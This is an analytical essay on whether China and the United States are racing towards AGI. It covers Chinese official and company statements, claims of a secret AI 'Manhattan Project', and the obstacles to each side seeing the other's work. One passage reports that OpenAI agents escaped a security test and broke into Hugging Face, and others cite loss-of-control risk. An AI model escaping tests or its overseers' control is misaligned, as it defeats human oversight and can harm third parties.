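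Qiushi published an article with a much starker warning on 16 November. As jacquesthibs describes it, the warning is that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The British mathematician Jack Good coined the English phrase 61 years ago for what would happen if an intelligent machine entered a runaway cycle of improving itself (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is less exact. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could describe any period of very fast progress. It is therefore unclear how the danger would arise, but the article refers to human survival under either translation.

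Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing down.

The November article's warning had precedents in the regulator's frameworks and Xi's speech. A commentary on Qiushi's website had also made the argument, in milder terms, in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. Zhong quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, gave the scientist Yann LeCun's opposing view, and concluded that people increasingly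 see the risk as real.

A People's Daily article published two weeks later gives the sceptics some support. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the construction of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), Zhang (2026) quoted Xi and listed loss of control among the risks, next to deepfakes and misuse of data, but did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. Zhang recommended practical measures such as safety tests, audit records and emergency drills. Zhang heads a provincial academy, so this one article cannot show what the leadership thinks, but it does show that the new phrase had not become compulsory. On present evidence, the Qiushi article means that the Party allows its most authoritative journal to discuss extinction from AI, but it does not yet point to a new policy.

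### What company leaders want

Chinese company leaders talk about AGI much more freely than the government does. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026. The transcript showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Leaders at Alibaba and Zhipu have also said they are pursuing it.

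During 2026 the discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI, with less and less human help. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers it a critical path to AGI and also sees new risks for human oversight. Chow and jacquesthibs quote similar statements from other companies.

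| Company | What its leaders have said | Who or when |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI is the company's goal | Liang Wenfeng, May 2026 |
| Moonshot | AGI and global expansion are its goals | Company position |
| Alibaba | AGI is a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal | Chief executive Eddie Wu, September 2025 |
| Zhipu | The next model should be "fully self-training" | Reported in November 2026 |
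| Xiaomi | "Self-evolution" will be the biggest trend in AI over the next year | Luo Fuli, lead developer of its MiMo model, March 2026 |
| Tencent | Recursive self-improvement is "a very plain idea" | Its chief AI scientist, reported in November 2026 |

Liang was speaking to investors, and a founder who is raising money has a reason to sound ambitious. But the meeting was private, so he was not trying to impress the public or foreign governments. Luo, by contrast, spoke publicly at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's leading state-backed technology event. She told an audience of policymakers and investors that developers had begun to see an "implementable and actionable path" to self-improving models, so Chinese officials have heard the idea directly from someone working on it.

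Stating an aim is easier than achieving it, and the Chinese companies have had less money to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Chinese companies' aims may be sincere but still out of reach for now.

Interest in superintelligence is harder to judge. jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence does not fit Wu's speech. In August 2026, two columnists at the Chinese business outlet Yicai wrote in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* that leading institutes and companies around the world were turning from AGI towards superintelligence, but that the step from one to the other still faced many obstacles.

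### Scholars who doubt the American route

Several of China's best-known scientists disagree with the most common view in Washington and Silicon Valley, that developers will reach AGI by training large language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that a true AGI must have a body with which to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, agrees. A language model is trained on descriptions of cups, for example, but has no experience of handling one.

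Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University has a more philosophical doubt about the common view that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous path. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet broken through. Yang sees a break, for instance, between a tool and an agent. If Yang is right, nobody can judge how close a country is to AGI by the quality of its chatbots.

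Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worries about how to make superintelligence safe. Developers now adjust models by having people rate the models' answers. Zeng said in the People's Daily (2026) that this method would probably fail with a superintelligence, and that a safer superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition and empathy instead of relying on rules that people had trained into it.

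None of this amounts to a lack of interest in AGI. Zhu, for example, runs an institute named after it. The preference for robots also suits China's resources, since it has a deep supply chain for robots and too few advanced chips, while the United States has the reverse. Thompson quotes an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to emerge slowly through contact with the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion inside software. Qian warns that if each country's idea of AGI depends on what it already controls, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

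Her warning applies to American analysts who look only for giant data centres, and to anyone who takes the scientists' views as typical of the companies. Zhipu's hope for a model that trains itself seems much closer to the American idea than to Zhu's.

### Is China racing to AGI?

According to Thompson, most specialists long believed that neither the Chinese government nor Chinese laboratories were putting much money and compute into world-leading models in the hope of building a machine smarter than human experts. Thompson thinks they are becoming less certain of this.

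Sheehan is still close to the older view. In his account, Xi thinks of AI as helping a huge number of industries, even though the leadership now cares more about it than about any other technology. Americans treat each new result or accident as a clue to whether AGI is near, while Chinese leaders look at the same evidence without already assuming that it is. This is compatible with Chan's description of Chinese developers as racing in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on AGI because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, finds that most Chinese discussion of AGI has little of the "epic, messianic narrative" that Americans attach to it.

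Sheehan accepts that the two countries are rivals and face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which both might be better off slowing down but each fears that the other would carry on. However, Sheehan doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says that specialists in nuclear security find that idea very hard to accept.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, thinks Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, a view he says makes him an outlier. The firms see themselves as fast followers, who can let American laboratories solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results. They are seriously pursuing AGI, but this doesn't quite fit the American story of a race, because a fast follower doesn't need to get there first.

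The company statements of 2026 make it hard to argue that Chinese laboratories have no interest in AGI. Liang's private remarks are the strongest evidence. The talk of self-improvement also suggests interest, as does a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human intervention. The Qiushi article weakens a separate claim, that the Party regards superintelligence as an American fantasy. People who fear an intelligence explosion could also decide that they need to control one.

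There is much less evidence that the state is racing. Its published plans contain no target for reaching AGI before the United States, and the phrase in the Five-Year Plan may not refer to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would one day wake up to AGI. The 2026 statements could be the start of that, or the government could just be watching its companies and adding another danger to a long list. A change in how the state spends money and allocates chips would be better evidence than another article.

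China's refusal to slow down also does not settle whether it is racing to reach AGI first. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government trying to reach AGI first would refuse, but so would one that wanted AI for its factories and hospitals and distrusted the people asking it to slow down.

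### How Chinese writers describe American race talk

Chinese state media present the race story as a product of American business and security interests. People's Daily Online linked the paid influencers that Wired had uncovered to a congressional hearing on DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, a government evaluation that labelled Chinese models "adversary AI", and the 2026 threat assessment by the American intelligence agencies, which ranked China as the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI. It called the assessment hysterical and the whole pattern "threat inflation", meaning that Americans exaggerate the danger to win looser rules at home and tighter export controls.

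American and British critics of the industry say much the same, and the article relies heavily on American reporting. It concedes that the competition is "indeed intense". It objects, among other things, to the claim that China wants to be the world's most influential AI power by 2030, which is close to the goal the State Council set in 2017.

American companies say that strict rules would hand the lead to China, but other Chinese writers argue that the danger is too little attention to safety. Zhong's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in blamed the accident on an American policy that leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. It also criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation, which implies that China has the balance right. In the People's Daily conversation with Zeng, the commentator Peng Fei said that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence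 at full speed. Zeng replied that AI must not become an arms race and that it would be better to go a little slower and lay solid foundations for safety. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offer a more careful criticism, arguing that comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads people into two mistakes. People overlook differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, because both are disruptive. They also think only of two rival powers and forget other countries and organisations, because the comparison reminds them of the Cold War. Su and Jia do not deny that China and the United States are competing, but they want governments to understand that competition accurately before designing rules for it. Their objection also applies to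 proposals that many advocates of cooperation like, such as an international agency modelled on nuclear control.

Chinese readers can follow the American debate about whether AI could cause human extinction in their own press. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a September Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The same newspaper attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. It had some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy.

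## Who has claimed that a secret AI Manhattan Project exists, and on what evidence?

The best-known claim that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was asking the American government for money at the time. Altman reportedly made it in 2017, but it drew wide attention only in 2026. People often mention it together with recommendations and predictions. In 2024 an American commission recommended that the United States start such a project, and two widely read works, from 2024 and 2025, predicted state projects that did not yet exist.

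### Altman's warning in 2017

In their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Altman had warned American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. He said OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, a blog commentary that quotes the investigation at length, dates the warning to his first meeting with the officials, in the summer of 2017. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the national security side of the episode on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

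When the officials pressed for evidence, Altman said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one of them, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

One official who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Some news reports made this sound stronger. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, wrote that the official had concluded Altman made it all up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that intelligence agencies had found no evidence of a Chinese project. The official's remark is about why Altman made the claim, and Altman could have believed the rumour while using it as a sales pitch. The remark also comes from one unnamed official, not from an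 agency. Still, that official had access to American intelligence and a professional reason to take a real Chinese project seriously.

Altman replied that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way", which disputes the wording but leaves open that he said something similar. A few days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he published a longer personal statement. In the passages that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes, he admits to mistakes in general terms, such as avoiding conflict, but does not mention China. Altman had called the article "incendiary" but, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, later said that this was a bad choice of word.

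The rumour Altman heard may have started with the State Council's plan to make China a world leader in AI, which came out in July 2017, the same summer as the first meeting. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the core AI industry and called for new laws and ethical standards. Someone who heard about it second-hand could easily have mistaken it for a crash programme. But it was a public industrial policy, so if the rumour did start there, it was wrong about what China was doing.

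Another episode from 2017 gives some support to the less innocent explanation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* summarises The New Yorker's account of what OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested that the company could instead make money by playing world powers against one another, including China and Russia, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous.

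OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says staff only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The reporters say they reviewed documents from the time, and that executives dropped the plan only after employees talked about quitting. If they are right, OpenAI's leaders were considering how to raise money from rivalry between states in the same year that Altman warned officials about China. That would make the official's verdict more believable, though it would not prove that Altman knew the claim was false.

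Kanchwala adds that Altman changed the Manhattan Project comparison to suit his audience, stressing urgency and national competition to government officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety.

Later events have not supported the claim. A Chinese project that began in 2017 would have had nine years to produce something, yet the country's best-known models come from competing companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Transformer found no state effort to pool their compute. In December 2025, Reuters reported on a secretive state-backed effort that people involved compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to build advanced chip-making machines. TheZvi thinks Altman's claim was false in 2017 however he worded it. That is probably right, although nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a small secret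 programme that achieved little.

### The commission's recommendation in 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how trade and economic relations with China affect American security. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

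The proposal would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others. The project would therefore resemble the original Manhattan Project in its funding and urgency, but private companies would do much of the work, and the recommendation does not call for secrecy.

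The commission wanted the United States to race but published little evidence that China was racing too. Its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), finds that the United States leads in AI models and total compute, and that China is having "mixed success" in AI. It describes "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced Chinese models, which does not sound like a single national project. The chapter also recalls Project 596, the state programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and two large research programmes that began in 1986 and 1997. These precedents show that the Chinese state knows how to organise a crash programme, but they are not evidence that it had organised one for AGI.

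Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who advised Palantir's chief executive and later joined the State Department, went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this claim against the report the day it was released. He found only a handful of references to AGI in almost 800 pages, all in passages recommending that America build it. Helberg did not answer a request for comment.

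Lovely also listed errors of fact and language:

- The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5 when it was launched.
- In comparisons of performance, it confuses ChatGPT, a chat service, with the models that run it.
- It calls OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company.
- It says that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", which appears to be a garbled version of a consultancy's definition.

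A more serious problem is that the recommendation defines AGI inconsistently. Its definition covers systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part and fail the second, so Congress would be paying for a project without knowing what counted as success.

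The mistakes about products suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft. They are little help in judging Beijing's intentions, which a commission could get right even if it got a chatbot's name wrong. The commission's lack of evidence matters more. It had a professional staff, held six public hearings that year and took testimony from 59 expert witnesses. Lovely argues that if such a body could not find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that is a reason to doubt there is one.

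The commission may have had evidence that it could not publish. In its letter to Congress, it says that its members received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. The letter lists some of the subjects, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance. AI is not on the list, but the list is incomplete. Members of Congress with access to the annex could judge any such evidence for themselves, but everyone else has only the public findings, which describe China as behind.

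Lovely's case is also limited because it relied largely on public Chinese documents and statements, where a government racing in secret would not reveal its plans. Lovely accepted this and did not claim to know that China was not racing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) took a firmer view the following year. It called the story of an escalating race to AGI misleading and contrasted Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

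Some people who wanted America to stay ahead of China also opposed the commission's idea. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy". According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they warned that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligent AI could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. A Manhattan Project, they wrote, "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". Two months earlier, Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. These positions are not necessarily inconsistent, since a country can try to lead without announcing that it wants a monopoly.

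*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a 12-month study of how the US government could set up and secure an AI Manhattan Project. The study team interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special forces operators, and concluded that doing so would not be easy. The closest thing to a response from the Trump administration is the Genesis Mission. The president compared it to the Manhattan Project when he announced it in November 2025, but it is a public programme for using AI in science.

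### Predictions by Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

*America's Superintelligence Project* credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with bringing the Manhattan Project idea into the mainstream, after people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. His essay "Situational Awareness" appeared in June 2024, five months before the commission's report. In it, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence alone. He expected leading researchers to move into secure government facilities and the intelligence agencies to become closely involved.

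In the essay, Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to make an all-out effort to catch up once it recognised the importance of AGI, but he did not say that such an effort had already begun. He argued that China would have a chance in such a race because its factories were learning to make fairly advanced chips, it could build power stations quickly, and American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that spies could steal the most important ones. His case that China's leaders would choose to race rested mostly on the assumption that they would see AGI as he did.

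Aschenbrenner later gained financially from the same forecast. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. He may have started it simply because he believes the forecast, but he now benefits when other people believe it too.

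*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is much more specific about China. In the story, China's leader commits the country to an AGI effort in mid-2026. The government merges the leading AI companies into a collective under a fictional firm called DeepCent and builds a giant data centre for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon controls almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the site. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the best American model.

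AI 2027 presents its scenario as one plausible course of events, based on trends in compute and on war games, and does not claim to have information about a real Chinese plan. But the scenario includes dates, place names and percentages, so a reader who sees only a summary could mistake parts of it for intelligence reporting. Tianwan, for instance, is a real power plant, and the fictional DeepCent sounds like a real company.

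The scenario also gives dates, which makes it easy to compare with events. By December 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek had still not merged. Moonshot had run short of compute in July instead of drawing on a national stock of chips. Export controls and unexpectedly high demand explain the shortage, so there is no need to suppose that the missing chips had gone to a secret site.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about the US government could still come true, since its deadline has not passed. The prediction that China would wake up to AGI is hard to refute because it has no deadline. Even the articles on loss of control that Chinese official media published in 2026 could count as a sign of this, although none announced a project.

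### Suspicion of hidden American programmes

China has also voiced suspicion of American AI. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called two American models a threat, but both were publicly known. His warning was therefore about what known American products could do to Chinese infrastructure, not an allegation that Washington has a secret programme.

An analyst in Beijing who believed in a secret programme could find some support in American documents. The commission, an official body, called in its 2024 report for an AGI project with wartime priority. The Tribune reported that the commission's recommendations a year later included a high-priority one, in a classified annex, on the race with China in AI and other advanced technologies. To the analyst, the Americans could seem to have proposed a Manhattan Project in public and then stopped talking about it. American officials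 would probably be alarmed if a Chinese state commission did the same.

The classified recommendation is still weak evidence of a hidden programme. The commission advises Congress and cannot start a project itself. Its secret advice could be about export controls, spending, espionage or the protection of American laboratories, and Congress may have ignored it.

The New Yorker reports that Altman asked intelligence officials for billions of dollars in meetings in 2017, and that one official was not persuaded. The meetings could also look suspicious to a Chinese reader, because Altman headed an AGI company. But it would be a mistake to treat them as the start of a secret partnership without evidence that the government paid.

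There is much better evidence that American companies have capabilities that outsiders do not know about. TheZvi noted that Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws when Anthropic announced its work with cybersecurity companies in April 2026. For some time before then, a private American company had a tool of great military interest that China could not have known about from public sources. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that other unreleased models exist, but this would not show that the US government runs a larger programme behind them. Anthropic's announcement also suggests that at least some of these capabilities become public fairly soon.

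### Sorting the claims

The table separates claims about the present or past from predictions. "Documented" means that there is good public evidence for the statement in that row, not that everything the speaker said was true.

| Statement | Type | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project | Fact | Documented | The New Yorker reported it, and Altman disputed only the exact wording |
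| An official American commission called for a Manhattan Project-like AGI programme in 2024 | Fact | Documented | The recommendation is public |
| American companies have had powerful models before the public knew of them | Fact | Documented | Mythos had found thousands of flaws by the time Anthropic announced its security work |
| China was racing towards AGI in 2024 (Helberg) | Fact | Plausible but unsupported | Some Chinese companies want AGI, but the commission published no evidence of a national race |
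| Washington is hiding a state programme ahead of the known laboratories | Fact | Plausible but unsupported | A classified recommendation on AI exists, but it is not a programme |
| The US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Forecast | Plausible but unsupported | The deadline has not passed |
| China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project by 2017 (Altman) | Fact | Contradicted | An official who looked into it dismissed it, and Altman never sent the promised evidence |
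| China merges its leading AI companies in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Forecast | Contradicted | The companies were still separate and competing in December 2026 |

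## Why can each side see so little of the other?

One official who heard Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project had the means to investigate it. Most people who hear such claims have only public sources, such as research papers, purchasing notices, company reports, speeches and conversations with colleagues abroad. Many of these have become less useful over the past decade. Governments closed some, companies closed others to protect trade secrets, and some remain open but have few readers in the other country.

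### What China has closed to foreigners

China's armed forces advertise many of their purchases. In 2021 analysts at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, went through more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. But in May 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to data. By then China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, had cut off many foreign universities' access to its dissertations and conference papers.

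Foreigners can still find some of the army's purchasing notices, and CSET later analysed thousands from 2023 and 2024, but it is hard to know what is missing. If an analyst finds fewer AI contracts than before, the army may have bought less, advertised less or blocked more foreign visitors from its websites. Analysts must also decide whether to publish what they find, because a good study shows Chinese officials which source to close next.

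Supercomputing has lost a public measure in a similar way. Chinese institutions used to enter their fastest machines in the Top500, a worldwide ranking published twice a year. By 2021, according to Western specialists, they had built at least two machines that could do a billion billion calculations a second, but had entered neither. Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing centres on its export blacklist, so the owners had good reason not to advertise which chips they used. They did not hide the machines completely, since a Chinese team won a major international prize that year for work done on one of them.

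Censorship also affects what Chinese experts will say to foreigners. In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's real growth had perhaps averaged about 2 per cent in recent years, far below the official figure. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities then banned Gao from speaking in public. Gao was talking about growth, not AI, but the ban gives a Chinese engineer reason to be careful when an American asks how many chips a laboratory has.

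Such conversations have also become rarer. In early 2025, according to the same newspaper, Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. They feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain someone as a bargaining chip. This was guidance rather than a ban, but it restricted one of the easiest ways to find out what a laboratory is working on, which is talking to the people who work there. Much of what Americans know about the aims of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes instead from a leaked transcript.

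### What Americans hold back

The American government publishes far more about itself than the Chinese government does, but it classifies much of what a rival would most like to know. In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The memorandum was public except for a classified annex, so a Chinese analyst knew that there were further instructions but not what they were.

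Companies are responsible for most of the remaining secrecy. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Outsiders knew the model existed but could not test it. Anthropic's Mythos was already in use before outsiders knew it existed.

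American companies also explain less about the models they do release. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gave the model's size, the type and number of chips used to train it, and the hours they ran. American engineers can therefore often learn more about how a leading Chinese model works than Chinese engineers can learn about an American one.

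Disclosure can still mislead people who read it carelessly. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators took the figure for the full cost of building the model. The figure became part of the explanation for an investor panic on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

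### Few readers and few visitors

Much of what each country publishes never reaches the other in a language people there can read. For decades the CIA translated foreign newspapers and broadcasts into English, and the public could buy many of the translations until the agency ended that service at the end of 2013. The number of American university students taking Chinese fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2021. Chinese analysts have an advantage because far more of them read English than Americans read Chinese.

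The imbalance among students is even larger. About 11,000 Americans were studying in China in 2019 but only about 800 in 2024, when more than 250,000 Chinese students were in the United States. The first Trump administration ended the Fulbright exchange programme with China in 2020 and barred some Chinese graduate students with links to military research. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Xi has invited 100,000 young Americans to exchange and study programmes over five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Even if they all come, it will be years before any of them are advising a government.

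Even when a statement is translated, the translation can introduce mistakes. On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the administration had begun "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him. In Sputnik's Chinese edition, Bessent speaks of 人工智能新一轮对话, "a new round of AI dialogue". The translator was right to turn "SI" into ordinary AI, but a Chinese reader would suppose from "a new round" that regular talks were already under way.

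### Many American voices and few Chinese ones

American officials and executives talk about AI constantly and often contradict one another. The week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 shows what a Chinese analyst has to interpret. On Monday the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. On Thursday Trump met Xi and told him that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On Friday Bessent praised an agreement with China on military AI in a television interview, but he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and played down differences he had earlier voiced with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions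 should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The Beijing summit in May had been just as confusing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described the friendly meeting alongside American sanctions on Chinese firms and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Chinese officials make fewer statements and repeat themselves. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. As China News Service (2026) reported, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity, that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles, and that the two sides were in contact about the summit. She didn't say whether the agreement would affect the summit.

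Someone used to the Chinese system may expect everything a government says and does to follow a single plan. If Washington announces chip limits on Monday and sounds friendly on Thursday, the friendliness may seem meant to hide its real aims. A more ordinary explanation is that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the president want different things. A Chinese analyst can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that one outspoken American, perhaps a commissioner who wants a Manhattan Project, reveals the real policy.

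Americans are more likely to err by reading too much or too little into a Chinese phrase. Xi called in July for AI to remain under human control, and repeated the call in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Someone who first meets the phrase in November may think Xi has made a concession, while someone who has seen it ten times may dismiss it as empty. Readers who compare each text with earlier ones learn that it is a settled position, though not what Xi would do to carry it out. They also notice when the wording changes, which is why the Qiushi article on human survival attracted so much attention.

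### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had tried talking about AI before. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese one.

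Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House described a candid and constructive discussion in which the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's Foreign Ministry complained in its account about American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments announced no joint result, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

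Biden and Xi themselves achieved more when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and neither side could verify it, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so it was clear that both had agreed to it.

### What came out of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, and China's State Council published its own account on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. They match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording, so the few differences are interesting.

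| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

An American who saw only the first column might think the talks were about superintelligence, when they were about AI in general. The White House also announced that both sides would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Perhaps Xi just didn't object to Trump's term, and the White House counted that as agreement. That the two accounts can differ over a single word is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only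 one government has announced.

At the end of the visit, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that an AI dialogue now existed but that there were "no specific new AI developments". Mills (2026) reported the remark in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* and took it as confirmation that the summit had produced very little. Mills also wrote that the two sides had agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents, but according to both official texts, they agreed to establish one.

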